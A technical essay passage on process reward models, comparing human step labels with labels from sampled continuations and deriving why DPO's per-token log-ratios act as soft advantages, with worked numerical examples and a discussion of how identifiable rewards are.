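Suppose a solution contains the incorrect step "340 + 68 = 398", and a strong completer corrects the sum in 7 of 10 continuations. Suppose also that a step in a solution to a much harder problem makes a correct substitution, but a weak completer reaches the right answer from there in only 1 of 10 continuations.

| Step | Human label | Soft label | Hard label | Label if success must reach 50% |
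|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sum, strong completer | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct substitution, weak completer | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

The soft labels reverse the human ranking, the hard labels rate the steps equally good, and the 50% threshold mislabels both. Yet 0.7 and 0.1 may be accurate forecasts of how often these completers succeed. If the strong completer succeeded in 9 of 10 continuations on the hard problem, the substitution's soft label would rise from 0.1 to 0.9, though the step itself had not changed.

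Comparing the value before and after each step helps. If the strong completer's chance of success was 0.9 before the wrong sum, and the weak completer's was 0.05 before the substitution, the advantages are −0.2 and +0.05. This correctly ranks the substitution above the wrong sum. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) classifies steps by the difference between successive scores, and process advantage verifiers learn to predict such changes directly. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) labels most steps by their success rate relative to the previous step, and a manual check changed 46 of its 450 labels. But an error can still leave the value almost unchanged if the completer repairs nearly every mistake.

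### How well do continuations measure correctness?

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) looked for both kinds of mismatch in real solutions. It used ProcessBench, a benchmark of 3,400 solutions in which experts have marked the first error, if any. Four completers with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters wrote eight continuations from each step. The researchers compared the experts' first error with the first step from which every continuation failed. They also measured how often each completer solved the problem from scratch, which is its value at the prompt.

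Labels that placed the error too early were concentrated on problems the completer seldom solved, as one would expect if it often failed from correct prefixes. For the stronger Qwen completer, labels that placed the error too late were concentrated on problems the completer usually solved, because it could repair the first mistake and failed only after more had accumulated.

For steps close to the apparent error, SCAN divides the step's success rate by the completer's success rate from the prompt and caps the result at 1. This correction compensates for a weak completer. If the weak completer in the example solves the hard problem in 1 of 10 attempts from scratch, the label of the correct substitution rises from 0.1 to 1. But the correction doesn't compensate for a completer that repairs errors. If the strong completer solves its problem in 9 of 10 attempts from scratch, the label of the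 wrong sum rises from 0.7 to 0.78.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels with the human labels in PRM800K, using seven completers with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Agreement was only 61% to 67%, and the largest completer did no better than the smallest. Math-Shepherd's agreement was 86%, but on a small sample of easier problems. Xie and colleagues then had a language model read the successful continuations and discard those whose success depended on explicitly correcting the step in question. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, agreement rose to between 67% and 71%, so most of the disagreement remained.

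Noisy labels could still produce a good model, since errors may average out in training. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team tested this in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) by training process reward models on labels from continuations, from a 72-billion-parameter model acting as judge, and from the human annotators of PRM800K. The table gives F1 scores for finding the first error on ProcessBench. F1 here is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on flawless ones. The last column is the share of problems solved when the reward model picks one of eight solutions.

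| Source of labels | Training samples | F1, all problems | F1, grade-school problems | F1, olympiad-level problems (Omni-MATH) | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9% |

The model trained on labels from continuations was the worst at finding errors overall, although it did best on the easiest problems. Its comparison with the model trained on a model judge's labels is better controlled, because both trained on the same solutions. PRM800K covers different problems and has solutions from a different model, so the advantage of the model trained on it may not come entirely from the human labels. However, that model used less than a third as much data.

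The ranking reverses in the last column. The differences there are small, and all three models did slightly worse than taking the most common of the eight answers (66.2%), so the reversal is only weak evidence that continuation labels are better for choosing answers. But it fits the idea that these labels measure something other than correctness. Picking the best of eight counts only the final answer, and models sometimes reach a correct answer through faulty steps, more often on harder problems. Such solutions should score highly with a model that forecasts the final answer, but not with one that checks the reasoning. A model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the error in these solutions 3.8% of the time on average, compared with 38.2% for a model trained on PRM800K.

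Zhang and colleagues found another sign that continuation-trained scores behave like values. To rate a whole solution with such a model, it was better to use the score of the last step than the product or the minimum of all the scores. For models trained on human or judge labels, the product and the minimum were better. A value at the last step already takes the whole solution into account, and multiplying it by earlier values counts the same risk of failure again and again. Correctness scores need combining because one bad step anywhere spoils the reasoning. (Adding up step scores during training causes problems of its own.)

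The Qwen team's final method combines the two kinds of label, keeping a solution only if both mark the same step as the first error or neither marks an error. In the 860,000-sample experiment, this filter removed about 60% of the data, yet a model trained on the rest found errors as well as one trained on the judge's labels. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a larger filtered dataset reached an F1 of 73.5 and solved 67.6% of problems when choosing among eight solutions. The filter favours cases where correctness and future success coincide. This makes the labels cleaner but leaves out many cases where the two differ, such as wrong steps that are later repaired and correct steps that lead to dead ends.

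### The case for scoring future success

For search, predicting future success may be more useful than judging whether a step is correct. In beam search, a model proposes several next steps, and the search keeps the partial solutions with the highest scores and continues from those. The aim is to find the partial solution that this model is most likely to finish correctly. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) ranks partial solutions by the process reward model's estimate of the reward still to come. If two branches of the same search have true chances of 0.7 and 0.1 of being finished correctly, the search should continue the first, even if it contains a mistake and the other doesn't. The score's dependence on the completer is therefore not a problem, provided that the completer resembles the model doing the search.

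A search guided only by correctness can also stall, because a model can keep adding true statements without getting closer to an answer. In the first phase of their data collection, Lightman and colleagues built solutions one step at a time from steps that labellers had accepted. Many of these solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made little progress.

Experiments only partly support this argument. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained on their continuation labels chose solutions to competition problems better than one trained on PRM800K. They attributed this to having four times as much data and to PRM800K's solutions coming from a different kind of model, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the label. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026), beam search with a process reward model improved the accuracy of three language models by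 3.4 to 8.9 points, while beam search scored by the models' own probabilities either didn't improve accuracy or lowered it. This shows that a separate scorer is useful, but not which kind of label it should be trained on.

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that tree search guided by a process reward model had no advantage over generating complete solutions and picking the best, even though it used more computation. The language model produced correct solutions, but the process reward model often did not rank them highly, and its scores tracked correctness less well on unfamiliar kinds of problem. This suggests that the reward model estimated future success poorly, rather than that future success was the wrong target. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) likewise cites work in which search with a perfect verifier was orders of magnitude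 more efficient than search with noisy learned values.

Counting successful continuations also requires an answer that software can check. A written proof usually has no such answer, so its step labels have to come from people, a model judge or a formal proof checker such as Lean.

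## Why is DPO's token score an advantage?

DPO gives every token a score, its share of the implicit reward, without using step labels. On its face, the score shows only whether training made the token more or less likely. The argument that it is also an advantage starts from the policy that maximizes the usual training objective, which is the average reward minus a penalty for diverging from the reference model.

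### The optimal policy for a whole response

Write π(y | x) for the probability that a model gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref for the reference model. In their DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues show that the optimal policy for this objective is

π∗(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / beta) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the average of exp(r(x, y) / beta) over the reference model's responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimal policy can produce any response the reference model can, but it shifts probability towards those with higher rewards. With beta = 1, an extra 1.1 of reward makes a response about three times as likely relative to the others.

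We can prove this by writing the objective in terms of π∗, which gives beta × log Z(x) minus beta times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π∗. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore highest when π = π∗, where it equals beta × log Z(x). This number is the soft value of the prompt, which is the highest average reward any policy can achieve after subtracting the penalty.

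Taking the logarithm of the solution and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = beta × log [π∗(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + beta × log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) exactly, because it sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry comparison of two responses to the same prompt. DPO can therefore replace π∗ with the model being trained and fit that model's log-ratios directly to the preferences.

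The log-ratio term is the implicit reward. For an optimal policy, the implicit reward of a complete response is therefore the response's reward minus the soft value of the prompt, which is a kind of advantage.

### From responses to tokens

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues repeat the derivation with single tokens as the actions. The penalty is a sum of per-token terms, like the implicit reward. Choosing token a at prefix s gives a reward of r(s, a) minus a penalty of beta × log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)].

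From here on, let V(s) be the soft value of a prefix, which is the highest expected future return from s after subtracting future penalties. V is 0 once the response has ended. As before, Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′), where s′ is the prefix with a added. Choosing the next token is now the same problem as choosing a whole response, with Q in the place of the reward, and it has the same solution:

π∗(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) × exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)] / beta)

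V(s) = beta × log Σ π_ref(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) / beta)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. The second line is the soft Bellman equation. Without a penalty, the optimal value of a prefix would be the highest Q-value among the next tokens. The soft version replaces this maximum with an average that gives more weight to tokens with high Q-values and to tokens the reference model is likely to choose. V is known at the end of every response, so we can use the equation to work backwards and compute it for every earlier prefix.

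Taking the logarithm of the first line gives the token score:

beta × log [π∗(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = Q(s, a) − V(s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

This is the advantage of the token for a policy that continues optimally under the penalty. It is also the original reward after potential-based shaping, with the soft value as the potential. (The paper's subtitle calls a language model a Q-function, rather than an advantage function, because its authors add the reference model's log-probability to Q. This changes neither V nor the token score.)

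A shorter derivation works when the reward comes only at the end. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) derives a special case of the soft Bellman equation from the chain rule of probability, which breaks the probability of a text into the probabilities of its successive tokens. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of every complete response by exp(R / beta), where R is the final reward, and then rescales. A token therefore becomes more likely if exp(R / beta) is higher on average among the continuations that begin with it than among all continuations of the prefix. The token score is beta times the log of the first average divided by the second.

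Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, proves the corresponding formula for the soft value:

V(s) = beta × log [average of exp(R / beta) over the reference model's completions of s]

V(s) is thus both the reward the optimal policy can expect from s after penalties and a weighted summary of the rewards the reference model would get from s without further training.

Adding up the token scores cancels the intermediate values. If the reward comes only at the end, the prefix score, which is the running total, equals V(s) − V(x), the soft value at the current state minus the soft value at the prompt. If some rewards arrive earlier, the prefix score also includes the rewards collected so far.

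### An example with four responses

Suppose a response has two tokens. The first is A or B, the second is a or b, and the reference model picks each with probability one half. The response Aa has a reward R of ln 3, about 1.099, and the other three responses have a reward of 0. With beta set to 1, exp(R/beta) is 3 for Aa and 1 for the others.

After A, the average of exp(R) is (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so the soft value is ln 2, or 0.693. After B, the average is 1, so the soft value is 0. At the start, the average over all four responses is 1.5, so the soft value is ln 1.5, or 0.405.

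The optimal policy picks A with probability ½ × 2/1.5 = 2/3. After A, it picks a with probability ½ × 3/2 = 3/4. After B, it picks either token with equal probability.

| Response | Reward | Probability under the optimal policy | First token's score | Second token's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aa | 1.099 | 1/2 | +0.288 | +0.405 | +0.693 |
| Ab | 0 | 1/6 | +0.288 | −0.693 | −0.405 |
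| Ba | 0 | 1/6 | −0.405 | 0 | −0.405 |
| Bb | 0 | 1/6 | −0.405 | 0 | −0.405 |

Each score is both a difference of soft values and a log-ratio of probabilities. For A, ln 2 − ln 1.5 and ln [(2/3)/(1/2)] both equal 0.288. The totals equal the rewards minus the soft value at the start, 0.405.

The token A earns no reward, but its score is positive because it makes the reward easier to reach. The b after A has the lowest score in the table because it puts that reward out of reach, whereas after B the reward was already out of reach. Yet Ab is no worse than Ba, since both earn nothing and both total −0.405. Someone who read token scores as a measure of local quality would wrongly conclude that Ab contains a worse mistake than Ba.

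The scores also differ from ordinary advantages, which average to zero at every prefix under the policy they describe. At the start, the average of the two token scores is −0.059 when the reference model chooses the token and +0.057 when the optimal policy does. Rafailov and colleagues show that the average under the reference model is always −beta times a KL divergence, so it is never positive. A model that has moved away from its reference therefore gives negative scores, on average, to text the reference model writes.

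If the reference model picks a after A only 10% of the time and the rewards stay the same, the average of exp(R) after A falls to 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, and the average at the start falls to 1.1. The only rewarded response still starts with A, but A's score drops from 0.288 to ln(1.2/1.1), or 0.087. The score of a after A rises from 0.405 to 0.916. The penalty for b shrinks from −0.693 to −0.182, because the reference model would probably have chosen b anyway.

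The scores of a process reward model trained on continuations also depend on which model completes the text. In DPO, the reference model has this role. Two developers who use the same preference data but different reference models should expect different token scores, even if both train their models perfectly.

### Can advantages express every preference?

DPO can only learn token rewards that have the form of an optimal advantage. This looks like a restriction, since an annotator's preferences could come from rewards for particular words, sentences or facts anywhere in the response. Theorem 1 of *From r to Q* states that the restriction costs nothing. For any reference model and any positive beta, every class of token rewards consistent with the Bradley-Terry model has a member of the form

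beta × log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)]

Two rewards belong to the same class if they differ only by potential-based shaping. The theorem also covers the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings of several responses.

Ng, Harada and Russell had already shown that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues show that it also leaves preferences unchanged. The token scores of a complete response add up to its return minus V(x). Both responses in a pair have the same prompt, so the same V(x) is subtracted from both and the difference between their returns doesn't change.

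In the example, suppose the environment gives a reward of ln 3 as soon as the model writes A and subtracts it again if b follows. Every complete response has the same return as before, so people who compare returns would make the same choices, and the optimal policy and all the token scores would stay the same. DPO can therefore learn the right policy for rewards given at any point in a response, but for the same reason you can't tell from its token scores where annotators thought the reward was earned.

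Later methods start from the advantage reading. *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) calls it the "implicit advantage view of DPO". Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *2D-DPO*, have GPT-4 rate each sentence of a response for qualities such as correctness and clarity. They then multiply each token's score by its sentence's rating, which they justify as varying beta from sentence to sentence. The theory permits this, but the result is the advantage under a different penalty, one that depends on GPT-4's ratings.

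### Step scores from right-or-wrong labels

The argument doesn't depend on preference pairs. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, train on complete solutions that carry only a label for right or wrong, and get scores for the steps as a by-product. They call the result an implicit process reward model. It scores a complete solution y with

r_θ(y) = beta × log [π_θ(y) / π_ref(y)]

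where π_θ is the model in training. (The prompt is left out to keep the formula short.) Their Proposition 3.1 states that the prefix score at any point equals

beta × log [average of exp(r_θ(y) / beta) over the reference model's completions]

This log-average-exponential is the soft value again, with the model's own score r_θ in the place of the reward.

The proof works backwards from the last token. Once the solution is complete, there is nothing left to average, so the two sides are equal by definition. One token earlier, exp(r_θ / beta) is a product of probability ratios, one for each token. Averaged over the reference model's choices, the ratio for the last token is

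Σ π_ref × (π_θ / π_ref) = Σ π_θ = 1

so this factor drops out and leaves the product for the shorter prefix. Repeating the step covers every prefix. In the four-response example, exp(r_θ) is 2 for Aa and 2/3 for Ab. Their average is 4/3, and its logarithm is 0.288, the score of A.

Yuan and colleagues describe the prefix score as a Q-value and an exact expectation of the outcome reward. The score is exact, but as an exponential average of the reward rather than an ordinary expected value. They define the reward for a step as the change in the prefix score, which is the sum of the token scores within the step, so the step reward is an advantage.

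The proof assumes nothing about training, so the identity holds for any two language models, provided that the reference model gives some probability to every solution. It guarantees that the prefix scores are consistent with r_θ, the model's own score for complete solutions. If r_θ is higher for confident wrong solutions than for hesitant right ones, the prefix scores will reflect that ranking before a solution is complete.

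Any loss that uses r_θ as its score will do, including DPO's. For separate labels, Yuan and colleagues use the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers:

loss = −[l × log σ(r_θ(y)) + (1 − l) × log(1 − σ(r_θ(y)))]

Here l is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. Minimising the loss raises the scores of correct solutions and lowers those of wrong ones. The loss is computed for each solution separately, so training can also use problems on which every attempt failed. DPO can't use those problems because it needs a correct solution to compare with a wrong one.

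Without pairs, the prompt constant no longer cancels. The prefix score at the prompt is always 0, for easy and hard problems alike, and this limits how high the scores can go. Suppose the reference model solves a problem half the time. Training can at most double the total probability of the right solutions, so if they share the gain equally, each gets a score of at most beta × ln 2. With beta at 0.05, the setting Yuan and colleagues chose, that is 0.035, which σ converts into a 51% chance of being right. Scores for wrong solutions can fall without limit. The model may still rank solutions well, but σ(r_θ) is a poor estimate of the probability that a solution is right.

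### How beta moves the blame

Proposition 3.2 of the same paper shows that the log-average-exponential lies between the average and the highest reward over the completions. As beta grows very large, it approaches the average, which soft labels estimate. As beta approaches zero, it approaches the highest reward, which hard labels estimate by recording whether any continuation succeeds.

Yuan and colleagues argue that a score between the hard-label and soft-label estimates could avoid the errors of both, because hard labels overestimate a prefix's chances and soft labels from a weak completer underestimate them. This is plausible but doesn't follow from the bounds. The proposition holds r_θ fixed, but changing beta in training also changes r_θ. Also, a score between two estimates can be further from the truth than one of them.

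The effect of beta is easier to see with a fixed reward. Take the failed attempt at 17 × 24, where the small model's chance of reaching the right answer went from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.2. Let this model be the reference, and let a right answer earn 1 and a wrong one 0. An optimally trained model would then give each step the following score, depending on beta:

| What the model writes | Very large beta | beta = 1 | beta = 0.05 |
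|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: "We need 17 times 24." | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 2: "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68." | +0.30 | +0.24 | +0.02 |
| Step 3: "340 + 68 = 398." | −0.60 | −0.57 | −0.07 |
| Answer: "398" | −0.20 | −0.30 | −0.92 |

With a very large beta, the scores are the ordinary advantages. With beta at 0.05, the scores barely penalize the faulty sum and put nearly all the penalty on the final answer. The optimal policy is so free to depart from the reference model that it would almost always correct the sum before answering, so the soft value after the mistake is still 0.92. A beta of 0.05 is small relative to the difference of 1 between the rewards for right and wrong answers. The comparison matters because multiplying all the rewards by some number has the same effect on the policy as dividing beta by it.

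A low beta therefore makes the token scores less useful for locating the first error, even when training works perfectly. The scores show where the optimal policy loses its chance of success, and if that policy can recover from almost any error, the loss comes late in the response.

### Why ordinary advantages don't fit

This derivation requires the soft advantage. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the reference model's ordinary advantage instead. Its objective at each prefix favors tokens with a high advantage, assuming the reference model writes the rest, and applies the usual penalty for diverging from that model.

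The optimal policy again multiplies the reference model's probabilities by an exponential, now of the ordinary Q-value, and rescales the results at every prefix. But the rescaling constants are no longer the values in the advantage formula, so they don't cancel when the token scores are added up. The remaining terms depend on the response's prefixes and differ between the two responses in a pair.

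In the original four-response example, the ordinary value is 0.549 after A and 0 after B. Zeng and colleagues' policy picks A with probability 0.634 instead of 0.667. Its log-ratios total −0.456 for Ab and −0.312 for Ba, although both responses have zero reward. Zeng and colleagues show that the ordinary advantage equals the token's log-ratio plus beta times the KL divergence of the reference model from the policy at that prefix. Adding these KL terms brings both totals to −0.275, and Zeng and colleagues' loss includes the corresponding term. Standard DPO has no such term, so its log-ratios fit the preferences only if they are soft advantages.

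### What the derivation assumes

The result holds only if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, with log-odds equal to differences in return. In the example, people would then choose Aa over Ab 75% of the time. If they always choose Aa, no finite difference in scores is large enough to match their choices, and the loss keeps falling as the model makes b less and less likely after A. If annotators disagree, the token scores become advantages for the reward that best fits the pooled choices.

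Both responses must also start from the same prompt, so that V(x) cancels, and run to the end, so that the last value is 0. If annotators compared the unfinished responses A and B and counted only the reward so far, they would be indifferent, because neither token has received any. But the optimal token scores differ by 0.693, which predicts that people choose A two times out of three. The scores would suit annotators who judge each opening by what it makes possible, as the regret account supposes. Training on responses cut off by a length limit raises the same problem.

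Tools break another assumption, that the model's choices fully determine the next prefix. Suppose a model can only run a search, which succeeds half the time. Success earns a reward of ln 3, and failure earns 0. The formula for whole responses would make success three times as likely as failure, but no policy can change the search results. The model's log-ratio is 0 in both cases, so it can't equal the reward minus a constant. Zhang explains that the soft Bellman equations still hold if Q averages over the possible tool outputs. The link between a token's score and its soft advantage therefore holds too, but fitting the log-ratios to the final reward no longer finds the optimal policy in general.

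The most demanding assumption is that the trained model is exactly optimal. Zhang's proof requires data that cover every feasible response, a model flexible enough to represent the optimum, and a loss of zero. No preference dataset comes close to this coverage, and Zhang warns that the proof doesn't describe what neural network training produces. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) also points out that the token-level optimum is hard to reach when the only labels say which whole response people preferred.

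Even if training is imperfect, the token scores are still soft advantages, because the identity Yuan and colleagues proved applies to any trained model. But they are advantages for the reward implied by the model's probabilities, which may differ from the reward behind the annotators' choices. A model could score the complete responses in its training data correctly and still divide each total among the tokens in a way that doesn't match the advantages under the true reward.

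## How much of a reward can be recovered from preferences or probabilities?

When people compare finished responses, their choices depend on each response's total reward. The comparisons don't show which tokens contributed to it. DPO still gives every token a score, so some of the information in those scores must come from its formula rather than from the annotators.

### Equal totals, different tokens

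Suppose that two token-level rewards, r and r′, give every complete response the same total. They can disagree about individual tokens, but only by potential-based shaping. To see this, let Φ(s) be the sum of r′ − r over all the tokens from the prompt to the prefix s. Each prefix has exactly one history, so this sum has only one possible value. Adding a token a changes it by r′(s, a) − r(s, a), which means that

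r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is the shaping formula without a discount. Φ is 0 at the prompt, and it is 0 again at the end of every response because the totals are equal.

The argument fails on a grid, where an agent can reach the same square by two routes. The accumulated difference might then depend on the route, in which case no function of the square alone could reproduce it.

In text, shaping is harmless only if the potential Φ has the same value at the end of every response to a prompt. Without this condition, any two token rewards would differ only by shaping with some Φ, even if one rewarded right answers and the other rewarded wrong ones.

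Preferences determine only the gaps between the responses' total rewards, not the totals themselves, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only those gaps. The earlier example has four two-token responses (A or B, then a or b), with a reward of ln 3 for Aa and 0 for the others. It has six token rewards: two for the first token, two for the token after A and two for the token after B. Comparing all four responses fixes three independent gaps, so three numbers stay free, one for each unfinished prefix (the prompt, A and B).

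### How probabilities settle the division

DPO's token scores don't have this freedom, because they come from probabilities. The probabilities of complete responses fix every next-token probability:

π(a | s) = (total probability of responses that begin with s and then a) / (total probability of responses that begin with s)

If preferences determine the total reward of every response up to a constant that depends only on the prompt, they also determine how likely the optimal policy is to write each response. Those response probabilities determine the next-token probabilities, which in turn determine the token scores.

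Counting gives the same result. Next-token probabilities must add up to 1, so at every unfinished prefix the token scores must satisfy

Σ π_ref(a | s) × exp(score(s, a) / beta) = 1

The requirement that next-token probabilities add up to 1 gives one equation per unfinished prefix, which matches the number of free values. Solving these equations backwards from the ends of the responses shows that the soft value is the only potential that satisfies them all. The equations therefore rule out a reward that gives all the credit to the last token, even though it would fit the annotators' choices equally well.

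The 2026 paper *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* argues that token-level credit is only "weakly identified", because training constrains the sum of the token scores and many ways of dividing the sum fit the same label. This is correct and compatible with the result above. The division is unique if we know the total score of every possible response, but training provides labels for very few. A token's score also depends on every response that could follow from it or from its alternatives, so the score of A depends on Ab and Bb even if nobody has labelled them.

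Suppose the training data contain only the pair Aa and Ba, and people choose Aa 75% of the time, as a gap of ln 3 implies. With beta at 1 and a reference model that picks every token with probability one half, a policy fits perfectly if it makes Aa three times as likely as Ba. That is one equation for three unknown probabilities: those of A, of a after A, and of a after B. Infinitely many policies satisfy it, including these four:

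| Policy | Score of A | Score of a after A | Score of B | Score of a after B | Predicted share choosing Aa over Ab | Predicted share choosing Ba over Bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True optimum: A 2/3; a 3/4 after A and 1/2 after B | +0.288 | +0.405 | −0.405 | 0 | 75% | 50% |
| A 3/4; a 1/2 everywhere | +0.405 | 0 | −0.693 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| A 1/2; a 3/4 after A and 1/4 after B | 0 | +0.405 | 0 | −0.693 | 75% | 25% |
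| Gradient descent: A 0.67; a 0.58 after A and 0.40 after B | +0.30 | +0.15 | −0.43 | −0.22 | 58% | 40% |

All four policies reach the lowest possible loss. The second gives the first token all the credit and predicts that people will be indifferent between Aa and Ab. The third gives the second token all the credit and predicts a preference for Bb over Ba that does not exist. The last row shows the policy that small gradient steps from the reference model lead to if the trained model is a lookup table with a separate parameter for each token at each prefix. This policy penalises the a after B, although that token actually makes no difference.

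Two more labelled pairs, Aa with Ab and Ba with Bb, would single out the true policy. Real responses have far too many continuations for this, so the token scores depend on how the network generalises from the few in its data. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* warns that they may reflect formatting, or other features that happen to accompany success. (Its remedy is to train the prefix score on the final outcome at every prefix.)

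The preference label gives even less evidence about the scores of tokens that both responses in a pair share at the start. These scores appear in both totals and cancel in DPO's loss, so the label doesn't constrain them directly.

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that the training data determine how close the learned advantage comes to the true one. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse because, as Pan and colleagues point out, the policy produces text further and further from the reward model's training data.

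### Why good responses can't all score above zero

The rule about probabilities adding up to 1 also applies to whole responses. Write r̂(y) for the implicit reward of a response y. Averaged over the reference model's responses to a prompt,

Σ π_ref(y) × exp(r̂(y) / beta) = 1

This is Yuan and colleagues' identity applied at the prompt, where the prefix score is 0, so it holds for any trained model. If some responses to a prompt score above 0, others must score below 0.

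For example, if all four responses to one prompt have a true reward of 5, the optimal policy is the same as the reference model and every response gets an implicit reward of 0. If all four responses to another prompt have a true reward of −5, they also get 0. The two prompts have different soft values, 5 and −5, but a prompt's soft value cancels out of DPO's loss.

DPO needs only the gaps, so the constraint does it no harm. In the cross-entropy version, as noted earlier, it limits how high correct solutions can score. If the reference model solves a problem with probability p, and training makes all the correct solutions more likely by the same factor, the limit is beta × ln(1/p), which the logistic function σ converts to

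1 / (1 + p^beta)

With beta at 0.05, the limit is 50.1% for a problem that the reference model solves 90% of the time and 55.7% for one it solves 1% of the time, so it is lowest on the easiest problems. If the reference model always succeeds, solutions score 0 on average and the loss can't fall below that of a coin flip. Adding a learned constant for each prompt would remove the limit.

The restriction may not be visible in the training data. Suppose a problem has eight correct solutions, each with a reference probability of e^−100, which is plausible for a long text. A model can make each of them e^60 times as likely and still use almost none of its total probability. With beta at 0.05, each solution then scores 3, which σ converts to 95%. But across new solutions sampled from the reference model, the ratio of the model's probability to the reference probability must still average 1, so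 a low training loss is weak evidence of how new correct solutions will score.

### What more data could settle

Such ambiguities have a long history in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer rewards from behaviour. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) worked out exactly how much one can infer about a reward from the policy it produces. Their agent maximises its rewards plus a randomness bonus of λ times the entropy of its choices. Apart from a constant, this bonus is a penalty for deviating from a reference model that picks every action with equal probability.

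Suppose we know the agent's policy perfectly. Cao and colleagues prove that we can then choose any function v of the state, and exactly one reward will make that policy optimal and have v as its value function:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v(s′))

The policy therefore contains no information about the value function. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, so n stay free. In the four-response example, this again gives six rewards, three known numbers and three free ones. (The theorem concerns endless tasks with a discount factor below 1. For text, the same formula follows by working backwards from the ends of the responses, where v is 0.)

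Cao and colleagues also show that we can recover the reward up to a constant if we observe optimal behaviour for the same reward under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. Neither condition holds in ordinary text generation, because training doesn't discount rewards and adding a given token to a given prefix always produces the same new prefix.

The alternative is to choose one of the rewards that fit the data. DPO does this through its log-ratio. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares criterion and gives guarantees on how accurately finite data can recover the chosen reward. More data makes the estimate more precise, but doesn't show that the chosen reward produced the behaviour.

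Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is used for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes which rewards would fit equally well even with infinite data, for several kinds of data including demonstrations and comparisons of trajectories. It then compares this ambiguity with the changes in reward that are acceptable for a given task. Shaping doesn't change which policy is optimal, so a reward known only up to shaping is enough to train a policy. It isn't enough to find a faulty step, because shaping can move the blame from one token to another without changing any preferences.

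In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced EPIC, a measure of the distance between two reward functions that ignores shaping and rescaling. It converts each reward to a standard form shared by all its shaped versions, then measures how strongly the two forms are correlated. Ignoring shaping is sensible if the rewards will train a policy. But in text, two rewards are shaped versions of each other whenever their totals agree up to a constant for each prompt, so a comparison that ignores shaping also ignores how credit is divided within a response. It would treat a score that penalises the faulty sum as equal to one that puts the same penalty on the final answer.

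### A reward for every set of logits

A stronger claim is that a language model's probabilities contain a reward even without preferences or outcome labels.

For each possible next token, a language model computes a raw number called a logit. The software turns the logits into probabilities by taking exponentials and rescaling. Soft Q-values determine an optimal policy in the same way, so Rafailov and colleagues propose reading the logits as Q-values. In the version with an entropy bonus of strength α, the value and reward are then

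V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a) / α)

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′)

The model's policy is optimal for this reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, in text, rewards and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one. For the last token of a response, Q equals r. One token earlier, Q equals r plus a value already determined by the later rewards, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier token back to the prompt. The proof depends on the model never being able to return to an earlier prefix.

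The result holds for any logits, including those of an untrained network that produces gibberish. It establishes that a reward exists for which the gibberish is optimal, but not that anyone would want that reward. Rafailov and colleagues themselves note that the reward may not be well behaved.

Rewards read off the logits are also partly arbitrary, because adding the same number to all the logits at a prefix leaves every probability unchanged. Suppose we add 5 to the logits of a and b after A. The model's behavior stays the same, but V(A) rises by 5, so the reward of A falls by 5 and the rewards of the a and b that follow it rise by 5. Someone who looked at the token rewards would wrongly conclude that A had become a much worse choice. Rafailov and colleagues identify this shift with the potential function in reward shaping. Next-token training depends only on probabilities, so it doesn't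 determine the shift.

### The endogenous reward

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, use this connection to extract what they call an endogenous reward from a language model without any further training. They start from inverse soft Q-learning, a method that looks for the Q-function that best explains observed behaviour. Applied to text, it maximises the sum over all training tokens of

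Q(s, a) − α log Σ exp(Q(s, ·) / α)

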